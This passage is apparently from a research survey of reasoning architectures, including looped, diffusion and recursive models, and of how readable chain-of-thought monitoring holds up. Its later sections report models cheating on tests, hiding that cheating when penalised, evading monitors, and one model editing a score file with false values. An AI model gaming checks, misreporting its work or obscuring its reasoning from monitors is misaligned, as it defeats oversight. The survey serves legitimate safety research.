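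The statement neither confirms nor denies looping. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, a model with 100 layers used twice would fit the description, and so would a model with 200 different layers. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers. Kahn (2026) comes closer to a confirmation in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, where he writes that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, and that Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later. It is still unknown how many layers repeat, how often, and whether the number varies by token.

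People also disagree about how much of Astra's success looping would explain. Without a chain of thought, Astra does far better than earlier models, and Hashim describes recurrent depth as a way for a model to do more of its thinking before it has to write. Raschka believes the reports of looping but thinks that better training methods and data account for most of Astra's success.

Experiments with small models make it plausible that depth matters. In the rearrangement puzzle that He and colleagues used, each doubling of the number of layers let a model follow nearly four times as many moves in a single pass. Astra's gains on multi-hop questions are consistent with this, though they could also come from better recall.

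Evidence from earlier models favours Raschka's view. Ward and colleagues found that the best models' no-CoT time horizon doubled about once a year, which amounts to roughly an eightfold increase over the three years after GPT-4. If Pachocki's figure also holds for the models of that period, their depth at most doubled, so much of the improvement must have come from training or from larger models.

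This reasoning is less convincing for the sudden jump in the no-CoT time horizon from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. Pachocki compared Astra's depth with GPT-4's, not Sol's, so the change in depth from Sol to Astra could be anything from none to a large part of that factor of two. To measure what looping contributed, OpenAI would have to train a version of Astra with the same data and computation but without repeated layers.

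## Refining a whole answer instead of writing it left to right

A looped transformer can use more computation on each token, but it still writes tokens in order and can't change one after writing it. Other designs start with a rough version of the whole answer, or a large part of it, and improve it over several rounds. Each round serves the same purpose as a written step in a chain of thought. Two related designs still work left to right, but one refines each prediction before adding it to the text, and the other predicts a whole sentence at a time.

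### Filling in a masked answer

A masked diffusion language model learns by restoring damaged text. For each training text, the developers choose a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1 and hide each token with probability t. The model then predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model called LLaDA in this way. Training minimises the average of

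−(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x_t)

where x_t is the damaged text and the sum runs over its hidden tokens. Dividing by t stops heavily masked texts from dominating the average just because they have more tokens to predict.

To answer a question, LLaDA starts with a row of masked tokens. In each round it predicts all the masked tokens at once, keeps the predictions it is most confident about and masks the rest again. When a round lowers the masking rate from t to s, the model masks a fraction s/t of the predictions again. With eight masked tokens and four equal rounds, it keeps two new tokens per round.

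One of the paper's examples asks how far Lily runs in 8 hours if she runs at 12 kilometres per hour for 4 hours and 6 kilometres per hour for the rest. A masked model could fill in the solution in this order, where each question mark is a mask.

| Round | Text so far |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12 × 4 = ?, 6 × 4 = ?, ? + ? = ? |
| 2 | 12 × 4 = ?, 6 × 4 = 24, ? + 24 = ? |
| 3 | 12 × 4 = 48, 6 × 4 = 24, 48 + 24 = ? |
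| 4 | 12 × 4 = 48, 6 × 4 = 24, 48 + 24 = 72 |

After round 2, the model has filled in the second product but not the first. It can fill them in either order because neither depends on the other. The total depends on both, so the model could only fill it in during round 1 by solving the whole problem in a single pass.

Filling in several tokens at once can also produce contradictions, because the model chooses them independently. If it is completing "? + ? = 10" and assigns equal probability to 3 + 7 and 4 + 6, it will write 3 + 6 or 4 + 7 half the time. Filling in fewer tokens per round avoids this but takes longer, so the main way to use more computation on an answer is to add rounds. At the extreme, filling in one token per round takes as many passes as writing from left to right.

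*Diffusion of Thought* (Ye and colleagues, 2024) applied diffusion to chains of thought before diffusion models of LLaDA's size existed. One version refined all the steps of a chain together, and another finished each step before starting the next. On multiplication, logic and school mathematics, a small diffusion model outperformed a much larger left-to-right model. A later method called d1 trained LLaDA the way reasoning models are usually trained, with fine-tuning on written reasoning followed by reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Speed Always Wins* (2025), the combination improved LLaDA's mathematics and logic more than either step did alone.

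### Changing a token after filling it in

Plain masked diffusion can't correct a mistake, because a token stays fixed once the model has kept it. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *LLaDA2.1*. They trained the model on texts with wrong tokens as well as masks, and let it replace a visible token whenever it gives a different token a probability above a set threshold.

Google's DiffusionGemma (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026) starts with a block of 256 random tokens instead of masks. In each round it keeps the tokens predicted with the most confidence and replaces the others with new random ones, but any token in the block can still change in later rounds. The next round also receives a weighted mixture of token embeddings for each position, much like a soft token, which carries some information about the alternatives. The model stops when its predictions are confident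 and no longer changing, usually after about 12 rounds and at most 48. It then freezes the block and starts the next.

The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) shows how revision can help when a prompt asks for the answer before the reasoning. The correct answer to its example, 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², is −25. Gemma 4, the left-to-right model that Google converted into DiffusionGemma, began with −1, worked out −25 in its explanation and then added a correction. DiffusionGemma's leading answer was also −1 at first, then −15, and finally −25 as the reasoning below it developed. The prompt puts Gemma 4 at a disadvantage, though, because a left-to-right model that is free to reason first doesn't have to give an answer before working it out.

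In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, again with the answer first. It changed its early guess of 9 to the correct 8 after filling in the square roots. In other cases, it became confident in a wrong answer before the reasoning was finished and never changed it. This often happened when the right answer had a different number of tokens from the wrong one, because correcting it would have meant moving everything after it.

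### Scores against left-to-right models

After pretraining, LLaDA scored 70.7% on GSM8K, compared with 53.1% for Meta's Llama 3 8B and 85.4% for Qwen2.5 7B, but all three had different training data. In a fairer comparison, diffusion and left-to-right models trained on the same data, using up to about 10²³ operations, did about equally well across six tasks.

*Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor, iLLaDA, trained on five times as much text. Before fine-tuning, iLLaDA averaged 63.9% on eight benchmarks, compared with 63.3% for Qwen2.5 7B. After fine-tuning, it fell well behind on harder mathematics, scoring 56.7% on MATH to Qwen's 75.5%. The paper attributes most of this gap to reinforcement learning, which only Qwen had received.

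The largest models in this family have 100 billion parameters. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) describes how developers made them from a left-to-right model by gradually increasing the number of tokens it predicts together from 1 to 4,096, then reducing it to 32. On the AIME 2025 competition, the converted model scored 60.0% and a left-to-right model with the same origin scored 55.9%. On logic-grid puzzles, the converted model scored 82.3% and the left-to-right model 87.6%. LLaDA2.1 added reinforcement learning and, in its slower mode, reached 63.3% on AIME and 88.9% on the puzzles. At this scale, a diffusion model can be nearly as accurate as a left-to-right one.

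DiffusionGemma allows a more direct comparison because its weights can still generate text from left to right. It has 25.2 billion parameters and uses 3.8 billion for each token. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. "Thinking" means the model writes a chain of thought first.

| Test | Gemma 4, thinking | DiffusionGemma left to right, thinking | DiffusionGemma by diffusion, thinking | DiffusionGemma by diffusion, no thinking |
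|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.7 | 96.6 | 96.3 | 95.8 |
| AIME 2026 | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 | 50.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 | 60.6 |

With the same weights, the model scored 15 points lower on the AIME when it wrote by diffusion than when it wrote left to right. A plausible reason is that diffusion performs far fewer steps in sequence. On these problems it produced an average of 6,445 tokens in 391 passes. Other possible causes are that the developers trained the model to finish in few rounds and that its answers were shorter with diffusion, at about 4,000 tokens each across seven benchmarks, compared with 5,200 from left to right.

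The last two columns show that refining the answer didn't replace the chain of thought, since writing one first raised the AIME score by 18 points. DiffusionGemma drafts each block of its chain by diffusion, but it completes the blocks in order, and each block can use the ones before it.

Diffusion's main advantage is speed. On one graphics card with one user, DiffusionGemma produced 1,479 tokens a second, compared with 303 for Gemma 4 in its fastest configuration. It doesn't save computation, since with 12 rounds the model processes every position in a block about 12 times. It is faster because a chip serving one user spends most of its time fetching weights and has spare arithmetic capacity. With more than about 32 simultaneous users, Gemma 4 produces more text in total.

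Results from one commercial model suggest that the accuracy gap isn't inherent. According to The Decoder, the start-up Inception calls its Mercury 2 the first reasoning model based on diffusion. Mercury 2 scored 91.7% on AIME 2026 in Google's tests, above Gemma 4, but Inception has not said how large the model is. Google's figures for rival models may also be unreliable. Google reports 45.0% on GSM8K for LLaDA2.1, but its predecessor scored 96.1% in its developers' tests, so Google's settings probably didn't suit LLaDA2.1.

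### Small networks that revise a draft

In 2025, two very small networks outscored large reasoning models on grid puzzles without writing any text. The first, HRM, comes from *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) and has 27 million parameters. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) describes it as two interacting transformer modules, each with a hidden state that it carries forward. The low-level module updates its state several times for each update of the high-level one, and the model produces its answer from the high-level state.

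Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified this to one network f with two layers and 7 million parameters, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It keeps the puzzle x, a draft answer y and a hidden state z, and alternates between two updates:

z ← f(x, y, z), several times

y ← f(y, z), once

Updates to z work on the problem, and updates to y revise the draft. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) lists settings in which TRM makes four updates of z and one of y, does this three times, and repeats the whole procedure for up to 16 rounds on mazes and ARC-AGI. With two layers, that comes to at most 2 × 5 × 3 × 16 = 480 layer applications. During training, the network's draft is compared with the correct answer after every round, and the next round starts from that draft. The network can use more computation on a puzzle by running more rounds.

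The tests were very hard Sudoku puzzles, shortest paths through 30 × 30 mazes, and ARC-AGI, where the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new one. The Sudoku and maze models each learned from 1,000 puzzles. The maze set has another 1,000 for testing, according to *Selection, Reflection and Self-Refinement* (2025). The table compares the models' accuracy, in per cent, with that of DeepSeek-R1, which wrote a chain of thought.

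| | HRM | TRM | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 27 million | 7 million | 671 billion |
| Sudoku-Extreme | 55.0 | 87.4 | 0.0 |
| Maze-Hard | 74.5 | 85.3 | 0.0 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40.3 | 44.6 | 15.8 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 1.3 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 28.6% and 0.7% on the two ARC-AGI sets, according to *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026). Large models have since overtaken the small ones on both sets. GPT-6 Astra did so without writing any steps, though it still fails to solve most Sudokus that way.

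### What produced the ARC-AGI scores

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, tested HRM and its components in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). On tasks the developers had never seen, the model scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The two-module design that gives the model its name contributed little, since an ordinary transformer of the same size came within about 5 points. Repeated rounds of refinement mattered much more, especially during training. Drawing on this analysis, Jolicoeur-Martineau reports that the rounds raised the score from 19% to 39%, while the two modules raised it only from 35.7% to 39.0%.

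The foundation also found that most of HRM's score came from training on the test tasks themselves. Each ARC-AGI task comes with solved demonstrations. A language model reads them in its prompt, but HRM trains on them, along with many rotated and recoloured copies, and learns a separate embedding for each task. HRM still scored 31% when the foundation trained it only on the demonstrations from the evaluation tasks, compared with 41% after the full training. The model had mostly learned each task's rule during training, so it could not solve a new task without training again.

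The scores show that a network can solve long search problems by revising a draft, while left-to-right models of 2025 did badly on such problems in text. But the scores don't show that a tiny network can reason in general. The developers trained a separate model for each kind of puzzle, with inputs and outputs in one fixed grid format, and the best architecture depended on the format. TRM scored 87.4% on Sudoku without attention, compared with 74.7% with it, but the version without attention solved none of the mazes. A question in ordinary language can have an answer of any length, and it usually requires facts that 7 million parameters have no room to store.

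### Improving a candidate by gradient descent

TRM learns how to revise a draft but doesn't score the result. Gladstone and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, trained a transformer to give each pair of input x and candidate prediction y a single number, the energy E(x, y), which is low when they fit together well. The model starts with a random candidate and repeatedly changes it in the direction that lowers the energy fastest:

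yᵢ₊₁ = yᵢ − α ∇_y E(x, yᵢ)

where α sets the size of the step. Suppose the candidate is a single number, the energy is (y − 5)² and α is 0.25. The gradient is 2(y − 5), so a first guess of 9 moves to 7, then 6, then 5.5, and approaches 5. In a language model, y is a set of probabilities for the next token, and the model still generates its text from left to right.

Each gradient step replaces a reasoning step. The model can use more computation by taking more steps, or by refining several random candidates and keeping the result with the lowest energy. The second option lets the model check its own predictions, but only against a learned energy function that may be wrong.

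Gladstone and colleagues report that their models' performance improved up to 35% faster than a standard transformer's as they increased data, model size or computation. Extra gradient steps at test time also improved predictions of text. However, their largest models had about 800 million parameters. The language tests measured how well the models predicted text, not how many problems they solved, so the results don't compare gradient steps with a written chain of thought. Training also takes a lot of computation, because developers have to differentiate through the gradient steps.

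### Predicting sentences

Meta's *Large Concept Models* (2024) describes a model that predicts whole sentences instead of tokens. A fixed encoder called SONAR turns each sentence into a vector of 1,024 numbers, the model predicts the next sentence's vector, and a decoder turns that vector into words. SONAR gives sentences with the same meaning similar vectors across 200 languages, so the model can work in languages that were not in its own training data.

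Many different sentences could come next, so a simple version of the model tends to predict a blend of them, as Deng and colleagues' emulator did with hidden states. Meta's better versions therefore use diffusion, starting with a random vector and removing the noise over several rounds. More rounds require more computation per sentence. In this design, a reasoning step would be a whole sentence, generated as a unit.

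Meta trained a 7-billion-parameter version on about 2.7 trillion tokens, but tested it mainly on summarising and expanding texts. It summarised well in many languages. Mathematics would be a harder test because sentences that differ by one digit have nearly the same meaning, so a small error in the vector could change the number.

Later work moved back towards tokens. *SONAR-LLM* (2025) trains models of up to 1.3 billion parameters that still predict sentence vectors, but the training measures how well the decoded words match the real ones. *Dynamic Large Concept Models*, from ByteDance, drops the fixed encoder and learns where to divide the text, producing pieces averaging about four tokens. A larger network processes the pieces and a smaller one writes out the tokens. Its average score on 12 benchmarks was 2.69% higher than that of a standard model using the same computation per answer.

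## What people can read in written and in hidden reasoning

Some researchers want models to write their reasoning in words so that people and monitoring software can read it and look for signs of misbehaviour. They would want this even if a model solved more problems by feeding back hidden states or looping its layers.

### Why hard problems leave a readable record

Korbak and colleagues note that only a written token can carry a late layer's result back to the first layer, so a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the text. Models also learn from human writing and tend to use words in their chains of thought much as people do. Together, these points give what Korbak and colleagues call the externalized reasoning property: on sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand that chain.

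The architecture requires a model to write out its reasoning, but not in ordinary language. A model could in principle give its tokens private meanings, and only the habits it learned from human text make this unlikely.

Korbak and colleagues also distinguish between a model's need to write a thought down and its tendency to do so. Models that exploit a flaw in a test often write something like "Let's hack" first, even when they may not need to. This tendency has exposed real misbehaviour, but a model could lose it without losing any ability. Monitoring that relies on the need to write is more robust, but it covers only harmful acts that require long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think that acts involving planning and avoiding detection, such as sabotage, probably require it, but they leave the question open. If a model can do a task without a chain of thought, a harmless-looking chain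 is weak evidence that it is behaving well.

Many chains in the faithfulness experiments left out a hint that had changed the answer, but an incomplete chain can still be useful for monitoring because it can reveal a plan to cheat. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that reading chains can catch cheating on programming tasks far better than watching actions alone. A weaker model can do the monitoring, as GPT-4o did for the reasoning model o3-mini.

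### Why developers avoid training on the content of chains

If a developer penalises every chain of thought that mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. The second is the risk of obfuscation mentioned in the title of Baker and colleagues' paper.

Training with more ordinary goals can have a similar effect. Korbak and colleagues list rewards for chains that are shorter, follow a certain style or contain nothing offensive. Training a model to give answers that look good may also make its chains look good, because the same weights usually produce both.

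Pachocki writes that OpenAI hid o1-preview's chain of thought from users mainly to protect it from this kind of pressure, and also to stop competitors from training on it. If customers could read the raw chain, the company would have more reason to make it presentable. Korbak and colleagues see the same danger but make no recommendation about showing chains to users, who could also report problems they find in them. They also warn against an unconditional ban on supervising the reasoning, because such supervision might turn out to make models much safer.

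The chain of thought may become hard to read even if training doesn't target it directly, because reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers gives a model no reason to stay close to ordinary English. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a later talk by Korbak, notes that models already use some words in idiosyncratic ways, though it is unclear how much this hampers monitoring.

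### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on these chains was "progressively diminishing". One reason is that models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions, which makes the chain harder to separate from supervised text. Models have also become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Finally, better pretraining lets them do more without writing anything, so they have less need to write out their reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues' argument depends on that need.

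OpenAI measured the decline in Astra's system card, using tests from *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025). A monitor, in this case GPT-5.6 Sol, reads a record of Astra's work and answers a question about it, such as whether a hint changed the answer, which steps Astra took to solve a problem, or whether its code cheats. The score combines two rates:

g-mean² = (share of true cases the monitor detects) × (share of other cases it correctly clears)

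A monitor that detects 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the honest work.

Monitors that read only the chain scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most chain lengths. Most of the gap came from Astra's shorter chains, which often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. More of Astra's chains than Sol's were empty or nearly empty. In three test environments, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length. It remained in two others, one about destructive actions and one about health questions. There, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its chain gave reasons that seemed unrelated to the change.

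Astra's wording also mattered. On programming tasks with no honest solution, Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same workaround as normal modular design. OpenAI does not think Astra's wording was necessarily deliberate.

The recovery at longer lengths helps explain the decline but doesn't eliminate it. In ordinary use, Astra writes shorter chains than the other model, and it scored lower in almost every environment when both ran at medium reasoning effort.

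Astra scored higher than Sol when the monitor saw only actions and final answers. Part of the improvement was real, because Astra's answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them, but part came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol. When the monitor saw everything, Astra still scored lower at most lengths.

The UK AI Security Institute read some of Astra's raw chains and found them more compressed than those of earlier models but still generally understandable. They contained more phrases with unclear meanings, though some of these would probably make sense in context. The institute also found preliminary evidence that the chains become harder to read in the later turns of long tasks. Outside users normally see only summaries of the chains, and in the institute's longest simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of those summaries were missing.

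When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded, but OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it had to write down.

### The dispute over hidden recurrence

Ryan Greenblatt, Daniel Kokotajlo and Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper, in which they asked developers to consider readability before adopting a new architecture, but they were divided over the reports that Astra loops some of its layers. Hashim reports that Greenblatt said the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Kokotajlo was also alarmed.

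Some researchers regard any such step as a point of no return. They want a norm that no company gives up readable reasoning for better performance, so the precedent matters more to them than how many loops Astra uses. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) describes a related worry that OpenAI has started a race towards more recurrent models. It also points out that looped models in academic research have not clearly become more recurrent over the years, although competing companies might behave differently.

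OpenAI says in its system card that it is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater control over what it writes in its chain. That control increased during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI found that it was correlated with Astra's ability to work without a chain. But OpenAI's statement does not address the chain's length. Looping could still have contributed to the shorter chains if it helped Astra do more in a single pass.

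Raschka argues that looping may let a model write fewer steps, but that making the model larger would do the same, as in the move from GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol. This is a good reason not to treat looping as a unique threat, but it offers little reassurance about readability because it implies that ordinary models will also need to write fewer steps as they improve.

A rule against looping would therefore block only one route to hidden reasoning and would not address larger or better-trained models. A limit on what a model can do without written reasoning would cover every route, but it would require more precise measurements than the current estimates for Astra.

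### Decoding continuous thoughts

Losing the written reasoning would matter less if people could read hidden states directly. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tried to read them in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, using Coconut and CODI, the two methods that feed hidden states back as input. They used GPT-2 Small with six continuous thoughts per problem.

The researchers first tested whether the models needed their hidden thoughts by cutting the thoughts short. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models usually gave the same answer with no thoughts, which matches what Aswal and colleagues found for ProsQA. On school mathematics, the models typically settled on an answer after half to two-thirds of the thoughts, so the researchers tried to decode only the thoughts from the mathematics problems.

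A continuous thought is a final hidden state, so the researchers could pass it through the model's output matrix and list the ten most probable tokens. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes per crossword and 5 per sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In Coconut, 30 was the top token for one thought and 40 for a later one, and the model then answered 70.

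The researchers automated the search by working backwards from the answer. They counted a solution as found only if every number in it appeared, either in the lists or in the question, before the result it was used to produce.

| | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|
| Solution found, when the model answered correctly | 93% | 71% |
| Solution found, when the model answered wrongly | 36% | 24% |
| Best of five solutions to other problems (correct answers only) | 7% | 2% |
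| Solution found for two-step problems (correct answers only) | 99% | 85% |
| Solution found for five-step problems (correct answers only) | 38% | 20% |

The low rates for solutions to other problems show that the search wasn't just finding numbers by chance. Some failures also came from limits of the method. In one case, Coconut apparently added three numbers at once, while the known solutions added them in pairs.

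The method is much less useful for oversight because it requires the correct solution in advance. Someone checking a model for mistakes or misbehaviour wants to learn what the model actually did. When the model was wrong, the search could at best show that the correct steps were also present. The sharp drop on longer problems is also a concern, although it is based on only 13 Coconut and 20 CODI answers at five steps.

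Finding a number in a hidden state also doesn't prove that the model used it, as Aswal and colleagues' comparison of CODI with pause tokens suggests.

### Editing continuous thoughts

Changing the hidden states is a better test of whether they matter. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, using Coconut and CODI versions of Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They first trained a linear map from the continuous thoughts to the hidden states at the end of each written step. The mapped vectors closely resembled those hidden states, which suggests that the two kinds of reasoning share some structure. But people can't read the map's output, because it is another hidden state.

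They then adjusted the thoughts as the models worked. Depending on the method, this raised accuracy on mathematics by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. The largest gain, from 50.4% to 52.2% on GSM8K, was for the Coconut version of Qwen3-8B and came from an edit intended to make the correct answer more likely. It shows that the thoughts can affect the answer, but not that anybody understood them.

Chang and colleagues conclude that continuous thoughts are faithful encodings of reasoning steps, but their other results suggest the thoughts play a smaller role. Removing all the thoughts changed only 10.7% of answers. Replacing them with thoughts from a different problem changed 2.5%, whereas replacing a written chain changed 95%. They emphasise that transplanted thoughts shifted probability towards the other problem's answer more often than transplanted written chains did (48% compared with 30%).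 Since nearly all answers stayed the same after the thoughts were transplanted, this is weak evidence that the thoughts contained a plan. A monitor that decoded the thoughts perfectly might still miss most of what determined the answer.

### Reading silent steps inside one pass

Ordinary models also reason silently within each forward pass, and Anthropic has developed a way to read some of those steps in large models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change to a hidden state affects the words a model produces later. If L is the last layer, the lens for layer ℓ is the average

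J_ℓ = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

over 1,000 texts, all positions t in them, and every position t′ from t onwards. Multiplying a hidden state by J_ℓ estimates its usual effect on the last layer, and the model's output matrix then converts the result into a ranked list of tokens. Averaging over many texts picks out what the model is generally disposed to put into words. The method Dilgren and Wiegreffe used skips this correction, which works for a final hidden state but often gives nonsense in earlier layers.

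When Claude Opus 4.5 answered (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, the lens showed 21, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 in the last layers. Researchers also asked a Claude model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the middle layers, and when the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, these swaps produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

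The researchers also tested whether the readable patterns mattered more than the rest of the hidden state. They built a separate representation of each silent concept and split it into a readable part, which the lens could express, and a remainder. The readable part accounted for about 10% to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers held the readable part fixed. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), deleting the readable patterns reduced multi-step reasoning to near zero, but the model still wrote fluently. A researcher at Google DeepMind has replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

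This is much stronger evidence than decoding continuous thoughts provides, because the researchers could both read a step and change the answer by replacing it. The lens still shows much less than a written chain does. It finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers, and it lists words without the relations between them. Where a written chain contains "21 × 2 = 42", the lens shows only 21 and 42, and the reader has to work out how they are connected.

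The lens can still add evidence about intent. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system but edited a score file instead. The edit was already visible in the model's actions, but "manipulation" also appeared in the lens as the model typed the false values. Pachocki also hopes to combine chains of thought with monitors that read a network's internal states.

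### From small models to large ones

GPT-2's continuous thoughts show that hidden reasoning can remain recognisable to people, at least for a few steps of arithmetic. But both Coconut and CODI learned from written chains, which may be why their hidden states resemble written steps. If a large model learned hidden reasoning mainly from rewards for correct answers, its hidden states would be less likely to resemble written steps. Deng and colleagues' early emulator lost its readable steps once it was trained only on final answers.

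Small models also solve problems for which researchers already know the steps. A frontier model may work on a problem that nobody has solved, using ideas that take many tokens to name, so researchers could not use a method that searches for an expected solution. Results from GPT-2 may also understate how useful hidden reasoning is, because a larger model might learn to depend on its continuous thoughts far more than the 8-billion-parameter models did.

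Anthropic's results avoid the problem of size, but they concern steps within one forward pass, so they don't establish that the lens would work on hidden states that pass through the network hundreds of times. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite a discouraging result from Lu and colleagues (2025), who found little sign of a structured chain of steps in the looped model Huginn and found that readouts became less meaningful as depth increased.
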